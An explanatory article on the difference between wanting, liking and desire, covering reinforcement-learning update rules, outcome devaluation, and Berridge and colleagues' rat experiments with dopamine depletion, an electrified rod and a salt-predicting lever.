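# When wanting, compulsion and habit act against what an agent desires

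## Wanting, liking, desire and stored value

A guest at a party says, truthfully, that they have had enough peanuts, and a minute later takes another handful from the bowl.

Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers study behaviour of this kind, in which a person or an animal pursues something that it does not enjoy, does not judge worth having, or has decided to avoid. Cases range in seriousness from slips and bad habits to relapse into drug use. Much of the research draws on studies of the brain systems behind motivation and pleasure, and on reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Together they suggest several explanations of the peanuts. The sight of the bowl may itself draw the guest to eat, the guest may be acting on an out-of-date record of how good peanuts are, or the guest may simply be repeating a movement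 made all evening. Only some of these mechanisms involve anything like a desire for peanuts.

### Liking, "wanting" and cognitive desire

Liking is the pleasure of a reward at the moment of receiving it. Animals cannot report pleasure, so experimenters look at their faces. Newborns lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar movements.

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, was the source of this pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, agreed and expected rats without dopamine to stop making the pleased faces, but they kept making them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of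 their own accord, yet still showed normal liking when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, a 2016 review by Berridge and Robinson, describes raising dopamine through electrical stimulation, which quadrupled rats' eagerness to eat without increasing their liking of the food.

On this account, dopamine produces a pull toward the reward, which Berridge and Robinson call incentive salience, or "wanting". Cues trigger this urge in bursts. A cue can be a sight, sound or place previously associated with the reward or, in people, a vivid thought of it. The cue grabs attention and becomes attractive in itself. The strength of each burst depends on the cue's past associations and the current state of the dopamine systems, so hunger, stress or intoxication can make a cue gripping that was easy to ignore an hour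 earlier.

The quotation marks distinguish "wanting" from wanting in the ordinary sense, which Berridge and Robinson call cognitive desire. Someone who wants a drink in the ordinary sense has a goal they could state, and usually some idea of how to reach it. "Wanting" requires no stated goal and no expectation about what an action will achieve, and it may not be conscious. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. They poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it after happy faces than after neutral ones, and did less of all three after angry faces. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. This is decent evidence that something unfelt can raise or lower motivation. It is weaker evidence for "wanting" without desire, since the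 effect appeared only in people who were already thirsty and who presumably also wanted a drink in the ordinary sense.

Most of the time "wanting" and desire go together, and "wanting" just makes the desire more urgent. The psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one marshmallow at once or two if they could wait a few minutes, and they found waiting much harder when they could see a marshmallow. A child can still prefer two marshmallows to one the whole time. On Berridge's account, the sight of the marshmallow adds a pull that competes with that preference. When a person feels such a pull toward something they have no cognitive desire for at all, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, call it irrational "wanting".

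### Cached values and present evaluation

Reinforcement learning starts from a practical difficulty. Rewards often arrive several steps after the action that earned them, so an agent needs some way to judge the early steps. The cheap way is to keep a number for each situation or action, recording how well things have gone from there, and to nudge the number after each new experience. This number is a cached value, and the standard rule for nudging it is

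V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the stored value of the situation the agent just left or the action it just took. The resulting reward is r. V′ is the stored value of whatever the agent faces next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes V. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V.

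Everything in the brackets is the prediction error: what the agent got, plus what it now expects, minus what it had expected before. When the error is zero, nothing changes. The V′ term lets the agent learn before the whole sequence has played out, by using its own next estimate as a stand-in for the reward still to come. The neuroscientists Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, note that much evidence ties brief bursts of dopamine firing to this prediction error. So dopamine updates a value in this theory and produces an urge in the other.

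A cached value does not record what the reward was. If a lever that delivers food has a cached value of 10, learning something new about the food cannot change that value. It changes only when the agent uses the lever again and gets something better or worse than expected. Choosing by cached values is called model-free evaluation.

Model-based evaluation works the value out when the agent needs it. The agent keeps a model of what leads to what and searches forward through it. In 2005 the computational neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, wrote the calculation as

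Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that doing so leads to situation s′. For each situation that might follow, the agent takes the value of the best action available there, multiplies it by the probability of reaching that situation, and adds up the results (the Σ). The search continues until each branch ends in an outcome, and the agent uses that outcome's current value.

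The idea predates the mathematics. In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map of a maze, against the prevailing view that they learn a string of reflexes. Part of the evidence was that when food was added to a maze, rats that had already explored it without reward learned the way to the food faster than rats new to the maze. Stored reward cannot explain this head start, because the earlier exploration was unrewarded.

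Cached values are useful because they need only a lookup, while searching a deep tree takes time and memory and accumulates errors along the way. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever method's estimate is less uncertain for the choice at hand. In their account both systems serve the same ends, unlike the picture familiar from economics, in which an impulsive emotional system interferes with a rational one. If they are right, an agent that acts on a stale cached value is pursuing its ends with outdated information rather than giving in to temptation.

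### Two levers

Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever for food, worth 10 to it, and another for water, worth 4. The rat then eats some of the food away from the levers and falls ill, so the food is now worth 0.

A model-based chooser works out that one lever brings food, which is worth 0, and the other brings water, which is worth 4, so it switches to water at its first opportunity. A model-free chooser compares the two stored values, 10 for food and 4 for water, and presses for food. The press brings nothing of value and leads to no further state, so r and V′ are both 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press leaves nine tenths of the old value, so the stored value falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31, 4.78, 4.30 and then 3.87. The rat switches to water only after these nine unrewarding presses, when the food lever's value is below 4.

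Nothing hangs on the number nine. With a learning rate of 0.5, two presses would do. (The example also assumes a chooser that always takes the higher value. The simulated animals of Daw and colleagues choose by chance, weighted toward the better option, so they would drift across.)

The V′ term makes a larger difference. Suppose the rat has to press the lever and then go to a tray to collect the food, with a stored value of 10 on each step and γ set to 1. On the first press after the illness, the lever leads to the tray, whose value is still 10, so the prediction error for the lever is zero. Only the tray's value falls, to 9. On the next round the lever's value falls to 9.9. The loss passes back one step at a time, and the lever now needs twenty presses to drop below 4. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* makes the general point that a model-free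 learner can readjust after a reward loses its worth, but does so slowly where many situations each have a value to correct. The paper takes this as a reason to doubt that "model-free" and "habitual" mean the same thing.

### The logic of outcome devaluation

Experimenters can't measure these numbers directly in a rat, so they infer how it chooses from its behaviour. In a typical outcome devaluation experiment, they train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then make the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return the lever and count the presses. A rat that looks ahead to the pellets should press less, while a rat that relies on a cached value should keep pressing.

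The rat receives no pellets while its presses are counted. If it did, each press would bring a pellet it no longer valued, and a model-free learner would lower the lever's value by the ordinary update. A fall in pressing could then mean either that the rat had worked out the consequences in advance or that it was learning from the unwanted pellets as they arrived. Withholding the pellets rules out the second explanation.

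Testing without reward also brings a complication. As the two levers showed, a press that earns nothing loses cached value whether or not the food has gone bad, so a decline in pressing during the test is uninformative on its own. The useful measure is the difference between pressing for a devalued outcome and pressing for one that has kept its worth. Neither is rewarded, so both cached values decay alike. An animal will press less for the devalued outcome only if it connects the press with a particular food, and that food with its present worth. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice had 45 minutes before each test to drink a flavoured liquid food. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another they drank a flavour they knew only from elsewhere. They drank about the same amount on both days, so general fullness could not explain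 a difference in pressing.

After a food is devalued, rats may stop pressing for it or keep pressing, depending partly on how long they have trained. When a rat keeps pressing, the first explanation to rule out is that it has not fully registered the food's new value. For some actions, an animal seems to need to encounter the devalued food again before it acts differently. The predominant explanation is that the animal's planning system has no other way to learn the new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the encounter makes the planning system more certain of its estimate, which then overrides the cached one. If the predominant explanation is right, a rat that keeps pressing but has not tasted the food since it was devalued is poor evidence of action against desire, because it may still desire the food.

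### What the agent desires, and how action can depart from it

Provisionally, we can define what an agent desires as the outcomes it would pursue given how it currently evaluates them. This is close to Dolan and Dayan's definition of goal-directed action, which must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to and aim at something desirable at the moment of choice. In this sense, the rat with the spoiled food desires water, whichever lever it presses.

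This definition is contested. Someone who thinks that desiring a thing is just being moved to get it will say that the rat evidently desires the food, and Berridge and Robinson themselves describe "wanting" as a form of desire. Theories of desire disagree about these cases, so the definition is provisional and serves only as a reference point. Three kinds of departure from it need to be discussed separately.

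An action's cached value can differ from how the agent evaluates the outcome now, as it does for the model-free rat. This happens when the outcome's worth changes faster than the agent gains experience of the action. More experience removes the difference.

"Wanting" can diverge from both. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, start from a stored value but let the animal's bodily state alter it when the cue reappears, with no relearning. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes the factor they use, κ, which is never negative. It is above 1 if the animal is more deprived than it was during training and below 1 if it is less deprived. If κ simply multiplies the stored value, a light that predicts food and has a value of 10 will attract the animal with a strength of 20 when κ is 2, and with a strength of 2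 when κ is 0.2. The animal learns nothing new between these cases, and the value it judges the food to have may differ from both the stored value and the strength of the attraction.

Berridge and colleagues report an experiment that is consistent with this account. They injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into rats' nucleus accumbens, a region that "wanting" depends on. The rats then worked harder for sugar while a 30-second sugar cue was present, but not between cues, although dopamine stayed high throughout. If the drug had raised the rats' estimate of what their work would earn, they should have worked harder between cues too. The drug also did not make them like the sugar more.

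Finally, a response can occur without depending on any value. Tolman's opponents compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, in which a stimulus comes in and a response goes out. A habit in this strict sense is a connection between a situation and a movement, and it includes no estimate, current or stale, of what the movement will bring. Some Pavlovian responses, such as approaching a cue that predicts food, also persist when they gain the animal nothing, but the cue's link with the reward drives them, not past repetition of the movement. Daw and colleagues treat habits as cached values. The devaluation test cannot settle whether they are right, because a rat with a stale value of 10 for the food lever and a rat with a bare reflex will both keep pressing. Offering a better alternative might distinguish the two. If the rat learns by experience that the water lever is now worth 12, it will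 switch levers if it compares cached values, but if the sight of the food lever simply triggers the press, there is no 10 to compare with the 12.

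## Rats that seek out a rod that shocks them

A rat that runs to food, or presses a lever for it, may like the food, "want" it, or both. To separate the two, experimenters need a measure of pleasure that does not depend on the rat pursuing a reward.

### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

The taste-reactivity test uses a rat's facial movements as such a measure. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes a version in which a thin tube opens inside the rat's cheek and a pump delivers a millilitre of liquid over one minute, whether or not the rat would have chosen to drink it. A camera films the rat's face from below through a transparent floor. The experimenters then watch the film in slow motion and count tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as disliking.

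The counts vary in the same way as people's reports about tastes. Hunger makes sugar more pleasant to people and makes rats lick more when sugar reaches their mouths. If nausea follows a sweet food, people come to find it disgusting, and rats begin to gape at it.

Berridge and Robinson gave this test to the rats mentioned earlier, twelve animals whose dopamine they had destroyed with a toxin. They kept the rats alive for over two weeks by putting a liquid diet into their stomachs. The usual figure of 98 to 99 per cent for the dopamine loss fits only the worst affected rats. Eight of the twelve had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum, a large region deep in the forebrain, and only three had lost about 99 per cent both there and in the nucleus accumbens.

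The twelve rats made as many liking movements in response to sugar as normal rats did, and strong sugar produced more of these movements than weak sugar. Both groups gaped at bitter quinine. The three worst-affected rats reacted much like the others, except that they showed slightly more disgust at weak sugar. With only three animals, though, only a large difference would have been detectable.

Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the loss of dopamine had abolished pleasure in the forebrain and left only brainstem reflexes. The brainstem can produce these movements without help, and a rat with its forebrain surgically disconnected still licks at sugar. Three times, they gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink followed by an injection that made them ill. Rats with a disconnected forebrain do not learn from this to gape at the taste. The dopamine-depleted rats learned it as well as normal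 rats did, although one of the three worst affected went on licking as well as gaping. So their forebrains still controlled their facial reactions, and they could still acquire a new dislike.

Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge note that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings of how pleasant sugar and milkshakes are, even when they are apathetic about these and other rewards.

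### More pursuit without more pleasure

Raising dopamine produces the opposite mismatch, increasing wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein scored rats' facial reactions to tastes while electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger. The stimulation activates dopamine neurons, among others, and made the rats eat more. Yet their faces showed, if anything, more disgust at tastes that rats normally enjoy, so the food seemed to taste slightly worse to them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review, cites further studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly toward sweet rewards and ate more, without any reliable change in liking.

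The lack of an increase is informative because the test can detect one. Morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens makes rats eat more and also lick more at sweet tastes.

Some researchers dispute the claim that dopamine doesn't affect pleasure. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when the sugar is diluted. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs that block dopamine also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that licking depends on motivation as well as pleasure, because a rat has to approach a spout and keep drinking from it, whereas a taste delivered into the mouth requires no approach. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that facial reactions are the purer measure, which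 is part of the dispute. The Parkinson's ratings are useful here because they depend on neither facial reactions nor licking.

Researchers also disagree about how dopamine affects pursuit. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changes in dopamine do not alter which food an animal prefers when the food is freely available, and matter only when the animal has to work for it. On this view, dopamine makes effort less of a deterrent but does not make food more attractive. Liking and pursuit could still diverge, but there would be less reason to think that dopamine pulls the animal toward the reward. This view fits poorly with the amphetamine experiment, in which rats with raised dopamine worked harder only while a sugar cue was present. If effort had become less of a deterrent, they should have worked harder between cues as well.

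The hardest question is whether a pleased face shows felt pleasure. Infants born without most of the forebrain make these faces, and they almost certainly feel nothing. Berridge and Robinson accept this and claim only that the faces reflect the brain's basic evaluation of a taste as good or bad, which may or may not be conscious. "Liking" in a rat therefore does not imply felt pleasure, as the everyday word does.

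### The shock rod

In all these experiments the rats pursued something they liked at least a little. A stronger test would use something rats dislike from the start.

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put rats in a chamber with a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire. The rod stuck out about nine centimetres from the wall and gave a mild shock to any rat that touched it. They had infected neurons in each rat's central amygdala, a region that helps mark both rewards and threats as important, with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein. A laser shining through an implanted fibre could then make those neurons fire. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod and went off when the rat moved away. Control rats had the same surgery and laser, but their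 virus lacked the gene for the light-sensitive protein, so the light didn't make those neurons fire.

Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far from it as they could. Many kicked bedding toward it, as rats do to defend themselves against a predator or other threat. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock but came back, often within seconds. They hovered over the rod, sniffed it and chewed it. They took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third.

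Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which neurons were responsible. In some rats, the laser stimulated central amygdala neurons of every type. In others, it stimulated only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors, only those with D2 dopamine receptors, or only those that release CRF, a stress-related messenger. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the experimenters removed any rat that reached 20 shocks.

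Over the first three days, rats with every type of neuron stimulated and rats with only D1 neurons stimulated both took about 14 shocks a session, while controls took 1.75. Both attracted groups spent between a third and nearly half of each session within two centimetres of the rod, which occupied about 2 per cent of the floor. Rats with only D2 or only CRF neurons stimulated avoided the rod, as controls did. Stimulating D1 neurons is therefore enough to produce the attraction, though stimulating other types, alone or in combination, might also produce it. The D2 group had only four rats and the CRF group eight, so the negative results are less secure than the positive one.

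On the fourth day the experimenters left the laser off and the rod electrified. Contacts fell to about three in the rats that had every type stimulated and about two in the D1 rats. On the fifth day they turned the laser back on, and both groups took more than 11 shocks.

Nguyen and Berridge also put an opaque barrier, 13 centimetres high, across the chamber. A rat on the other side could see the rod only by standing on its hind legs. When a rat climbed over and touched the rod, an experimenter lifted the rat back to the safe side. In 20 minutes, rats with every type stimulated made about 12 crossings that ended in a shock, D1 rats made about 10, and controls made 1.4. Controls climbed the barrier about seven times each, but on most of those crossings they left the rod alone.

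Numbing could partly explain this behavior, since the central amygdala influences pain. Neither study could score how much the rats liked the rod, because it had no taste for them to react to, so the evidence is indirect. The rats still flinched while the laser was on, and they quickly began avoiding the rod when the laser was off. Warlow and colleagues found some sign of partial numbing in the three rats that worked hardest for the laser by itself, which also chewed the rod longest. But they thought a stronger attraction to the rod would explain this equally well.

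### Were the rats working for the laser?

A rod that gives only shocks should acquire a low cached value. But if the laser stimulation is itself a reward, the rod gives a reward and a shock together, and a rat might tolerate the shock to get the reward. An ordinary learner would then approach the rod, and we would not need to suppose any "wanting" beyond the rod's learned value. The fourth day's result also fits this explanation, because with a high learning rate, two or three touches without the laser would be enough to lower the rod's cached value.

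Both studies therefore tested whether rats would work for the laser with no rod present. Warlow and colleagues let rats touch an empty metal spout for a burst of stimulation, and 22 of 29 showed no strong interest. Nguyen and Berridge's rats were more interested. Both the D1 group and the group with every type stimulated worked for the laser, and some rats earned over a thousand bursts in a session. But 11 of the 35 rats they compared did not work for it at all.

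Those 11 are the important animals, because they sought out the rod as well.

| Neurons stimulated | Shocks per session, rats that worked for the laser | Shocks per session, rats that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Every type | 16.9 (12 rats) | 14.5 (7 rats) |
| D1 only | 17.1 (12 rats) | 13.8 (4 rats) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but with groups this small, that is only weak evidence that there is no real difference. Other comparisons show differences in the same direction. For example, D1 rats that worked for the laser made about 12 shocked crossings of the barrier, while those that did not made about 6. Wanting the stimulation itself probably added to the attraction in some rats, but it does not explain well why rats that would not touch a spout to get it still took about 14 shocks a session.

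The layout of the chamber also counts against the idea. The laser came on when a rat was within two centimetres of the rod, so a rat could have had as much stimulation as it wanted by sitting beside the rod without touching it, but none did.

Nguyen and Berridge then offered some of the rats a similar rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock. Stimulated rats touched it no more than controls did, and no more with the laser on than with it off. If the rats had merely tolerated the shock to get the laser, they should have touched this rod at least as much as the one that shocked them. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the shock contributed to the attraction.

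The raw counts are about what we would expect if the laser merely stopped shocks from putting rats off. Stimulated rats touched the harmless rod 18 to 20 times, at least as often as the electrified one. Only the controls touched the electrified rod much less often, fewer than twice compared with about 25 times for the harmless rod. But this explanation would not account for the chewing in the earlier study, where stimulated rats chewed the electrified rod and never chewed a harmless copy.

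Warlow and colleagues suggest that amygdala stimulation amplifies a response that some strong event has already started. Sugar, cocaine and a shock all excite the brain's motivational circuits, while plain metal barely does, which would explain why the same stimulation did so little at an empty spout. In another part of the study, rats offered sugar and cocaine chose sugar almost exclusively when the laser accompanied it, and chose cocaine when the laser accompanied cocaine. The suggestion does not yet explain why a shock should start an attraction for the laser to amplify rather than a fear.

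### The rod or the shock

Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shock, although the title of the 2025 paper refers to "wanting what hurts". On this reading, the rod had become an attractive cue, like a light that predicts food, and the rats were shocked because they could not stay away from it.

The rats' movements support this. They examined the rod closely rather than throwing themselves on it, and Warlow and colleagues saw some of them hold a paw back for a moment, as though avoiding the shock, before touching the rod anyway. Rats tend to nibble metal objects that predict sugar or cocaine, and every D1 rat nibbled, bit or chewed the rod at least once.

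Other cues connected with the rod became attractive too. Nguyen and Berridge had dabbed a scent of vanilla or orange beneath it. Later, with no rod or laser present, D1 rats spent 571 seconds of a 15-minute test on the side of a box with that scent, and 329 on the side with a scent from their home cage. They also poked their noses into holes about twice as often on a day when poking could trigger a sound they had heard near the rod as on a day when it could trigger a sound from home. But they poked the hole that did nothing as much as the one that worked, so the sound may only have excited them. In the earlier study, rats favoured the hole that produced the sound. The sound had accompanied the laser as well as the shocks, so neither result shows that its link with shock made it attractive.

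The best evidence that shock itself had not become attractive comes from a different procedure. Warlow and colleagues played a tone before an inescapable shock through the floor and ran the laser during both. Some of these rats had earlier been through the rod experiment. The rats froze for longer when the laser accompanied the tone than when it did not, and they later avoided a scent from the chamber. If the stimulation had made shocks desirable, the tone should have become welcome. The floor shock was stronger than the rod's, and the experimenters do not know whether its strength, its inescapability or the lack of a location to approach turned the effect from attraction to fear.

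## Rats drawn to a cue for salt they have only known as disgusting

Rats can face salt shortages in nature, unlike laser stimulation of the amygdala, and these shortages can change what they pursue just as abruptly. Rats find very salty water disgusting, but they drink it eagerly when their bodies lack sodium. Because laboratory feed contains plenty of salt, an experimenter can cause the first shortage of a rat's life, then observe how the rat responds to a cue for salt before it has had any chance to learn that salt now tastes good.

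### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran this experiment on twelve rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author on addiction.) Each rat had a tube in its cheek, as in the taste-reactivity test. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then the tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The squirts came whatever the rat did. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

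One night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce the bodily signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and gnawed it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never earned them anything. One rat went to the slot before the lever had come out. The rats treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the third, so the shortage had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

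Later that day the salt lever led to salt water again, and the rats made 40 times as many liking movements at the taste as on any previous day, but the lever became no more attractive. Five days later, when the rats had replenished their sodium, the lever lost its attraction and some of the old repulsion returned. If the rats had been going by experience, the lever should have stayed attractive, because they had liked salt that strong the last time they tasted it.

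Experimenters had known since the 1960s that rats short of sodium will press a lever that once delivered salt, and later found that they will drink almond- or banana-flavoured water that once contained it. Neither result showed whether the cue itself had become attractive or the rats had only learned to use it to relieve an unpleasant need. In the newer experiment the rats gnawed a dry metal lever, which could not relieve that need, so the result suggests that the cue itself had become attractive.

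Brain recordings made a few years earlier had provided similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats heard one tone before very salty water and another before sugar water, while electrodes recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the nucleus accumbens's output. At first the neurons fired strongly only to the sugar tone. After sodium depletion they fired at least as strongly to the salt tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in the new state. The firing was not a by-product of approach, because a tone is not an object that a rat can approach and gnaw.

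Dopamine's role is less clear. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The lever and the salt shortage together raised Fos by more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie, but Fos does not show how much dopamine those neurons released. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports direct recordings of dopamine neurons, but these show responses to the taste of salt, not to a cue for it. In normal rats, the taste pushed the neurons' activity below its resting level. In salt-depleted rats, it set off bigger peaks than sugar had.

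### "Wanting" as a cached value

In 2003 the computational neuroscientists McClure, Daw and Montague proposed a way to join the two theories of dopamine. In Zhang and colleagues' account of the proposal, a cue's incentive salience is its cached value, which prediction errors build up one pairing at a time. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) instead describe the prediction error itself as the incentive salience. The difference matters little here, because when a cue appears without warning, no reward has arrived yet and the rat was expecting nothing, so the prediction error is γ times the cue's cached value. On both readings, the rat's past experience with the cue determines how strongly the cue attracts it.

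The salt lever is a problem for this proposal. Suppose that training left the lever with a cached value of −1.3. The update rule does not include sodium shortage, so the value is still −1.3 when the lever first comes out, and the rat should back away. If no salt follows, the rat gets 0 instead of the expected −1.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises to −1.17, and after the next presentation to −1.05. Further presentations bring it closer to zero but never above it. A rat relying on this value could slowly stop minding the lever, but it would have no reason to gnaw it.

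Adding that dopamine also makes all behaviour more vigorous does not help the proposal, because extra vigour should have made the rats retreat from the salt lever faster or approach the sugar lever more eagerly, and they did neither.

Another possible explanation is that the rat stores a separate value for each bodily state. A rat that had never been short of sodium would have no value stored for that state. These rats may have had some experience of it, since any rat may occasionally run slightly low on sodium and then eat slightly salty feed. But that would only teach a rat that saltiness is good when it needs salt. To apply this to a metal lever, its brain must register that the lever signals salt, and a cached value doesn't record what the reward was.

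### Letting the body change the value

The alternative has older roots. In the 1970s the psychologist Dalbir Bindra suggested that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the body's current state, just as warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold. Berridge traces incentive salience to these two ideas, and Zhang and colleagues turned them into a formula:

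Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Ṽ is how strongly the cue attracts the animal now. rₜ is the learned reward paired directly with the cue, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the ordinary cached value of whatever comes next. κ represents the bodily state, and r̃ is the reward after κ alters it. When κ is 1, the bodily state is the same as in training and the formula gives the usual cached value.

In the simpler version described earlier for a food cue, r̃ is κ times r. If r is −1.3 and κ is 5, the product is −6.5, so this version wrongly predicts that sodium shortage makes the salt lever more repulsive. Zhang and colleagues therefore use r + log κ for cases where something bad becomes good. With natural logarithms, −1.3 + log 5 is about 0.3, so the lever becomes mildly attractive.

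Adding the same amount to each value preserves the order of preference, which fits real reversals, where the best of a group usually stays the best. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order too. Of three strengths of salt water, the one the rat had hated most would become its favourite.

The formula describes the salt reversal well but is a weak explanation of it. Zhang and colleagues chose the additive version because they knew the value changes sign, and they have to give salt its own κ because the formula would otherwise predict that the sugar lever became more attractive too.

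It makes a more distinctive prediction when two cues come in a row. Suppose one cue leads to a second, which leads at once to sugar worth 1, and γ is 0.9. After training, the later cue has a value of 1 and the earlier cue a value of 0.9. A drug now raises κ to 3. The sugar immediately follows the later cue, so that cue's pull rises to 3 × 1 = 3. No reward immediately follows the earlier cue, so its pull stays at 3 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The second term is the later cue's cached value discounted by γ, and κ does not change cached values.

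| | Earlier cue | Later cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values, before any new learning | 0.9 | 1 |
| The κ formula | 0.9 | 3 |
| Full look-ahead, if the rat now values the sugar at 3 | 2.7 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues compare this with recordings from the ventral pallidum of rats trained on such a sequence. Some of the rats had received repeated heavy doses of amphetamine and then none for a month, which sensitizes the dopamine systems, so that they react more strongly from then on. The experimenters tested the rats both with and without a fresh dose. In untreated rats, the neurons responded most to the earlier cue. Sensitization and fresh amphetamine each shifted the balance toward the later cue, and the two together shifted it further. The response to the sugar itself did not change. The shift appeared from the first presentations, before the rats had received the sugar in their new state,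 so a cached value could not have produced it.

The neurons' firing matches the formula less closely than it appears to. Without any drug, the formula predicts slightly more "wanting" for the later cue than for the earlier one, yet the untreated neurons responded more to the earlier cue. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a prediction-error signal, which is largest at the first sign of sugar. If so, the same neurons carry a prediction-error signal normally and more of a "wanting" signal under amphetamine. That is possible, but then their firing is not a direct measure of "wanting". The rats' behaviour supports the formula better, because they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the later cue than during the earlier one.

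### Does the rat predict salt?

Dayan and Berridge instead think the salt lever shows that a Pavlovian response can rest on model-based evaluation. Most theorists had assumed that responses to cues were purely model-free. Peter Dayan had helped develop the theory of two competing systems described earlier, in which model-based evaluation belongs to planned action.

The κ formula requires the brain to know which reward the lever predicts, so that it applies the κ for salt and not the one for sugar. The brain must also separate the immediate reward from the cached value of what follows, and know what does follow. Dayan and Berridge point out that this information together is a model of the environment. They read the formula as a short-cut in which the brain looks one step ahead and relies on cached values from there on. Chess programs do something similar when they search a few moves deep and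 then estimate how good the resulting position is.

This reading also makes sense of an older finding they cite. When a food's value changes, cues that an animal has learned about directly with the food change their effect at once, while cues it has learned about only through another cue change less. A system that looks one step ahead would behave this way.

The model may be very simple. Pavlov thought that a cue comes to activate the same sensory regions of the brain as the thing it predicts. If the lever activates the brain's response to saltiness, whatever makes salt attractive to a salt-depleted rat could also make the lever attractive. The rat does not confuse the lever with salt, just as a hungry rat that learns that another rat's arrival means food approaches and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it. Rats without a neocortex still revalue what they have learned about salt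 when they first become short of it, so the process does not require the parts of the brain usually credited with planning.

So the disagreement between "cached" and "model-based" accounts is partly about how to define the two terms. *Reward Bases*, for instance, describes a learner that stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by bodily need, which allows instant revaluation without any search. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats needed a sensory memory of saltiness, but deny that the rats had any memory of salt being good. Their denial seems right, and it rules out a single cached value, but the rats could still have predicted salt and valued it according to their present need.

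Berridge and colleagues make the larger claim that "wanting" is separate from predicted value. The salt lever is excellent evidence for this if predicted value means the value learned from past experience, but hardly evidence at all if it means what the rat expects of salt today. More than 80 per cent of the rats made liking movements at the lever itself, before any salt arrived, so they may well have been correctly expecting a pleasant taste. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sodium depletion raises "wanting" and liking together.

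The amphetamine injections described earlier are better evidence for the stronger claim, because they made a sugar cue more compelling without making the sugar more pleasant. But no one measured what the rats expected. The experimenters inferred from the steady rate of work between cues that the rats' expectations had not changed.

### Rats that must taste before they work

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of the salt lever result. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull without reward. Sugar water should now have been the more valuable reward, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did favour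 the lever.

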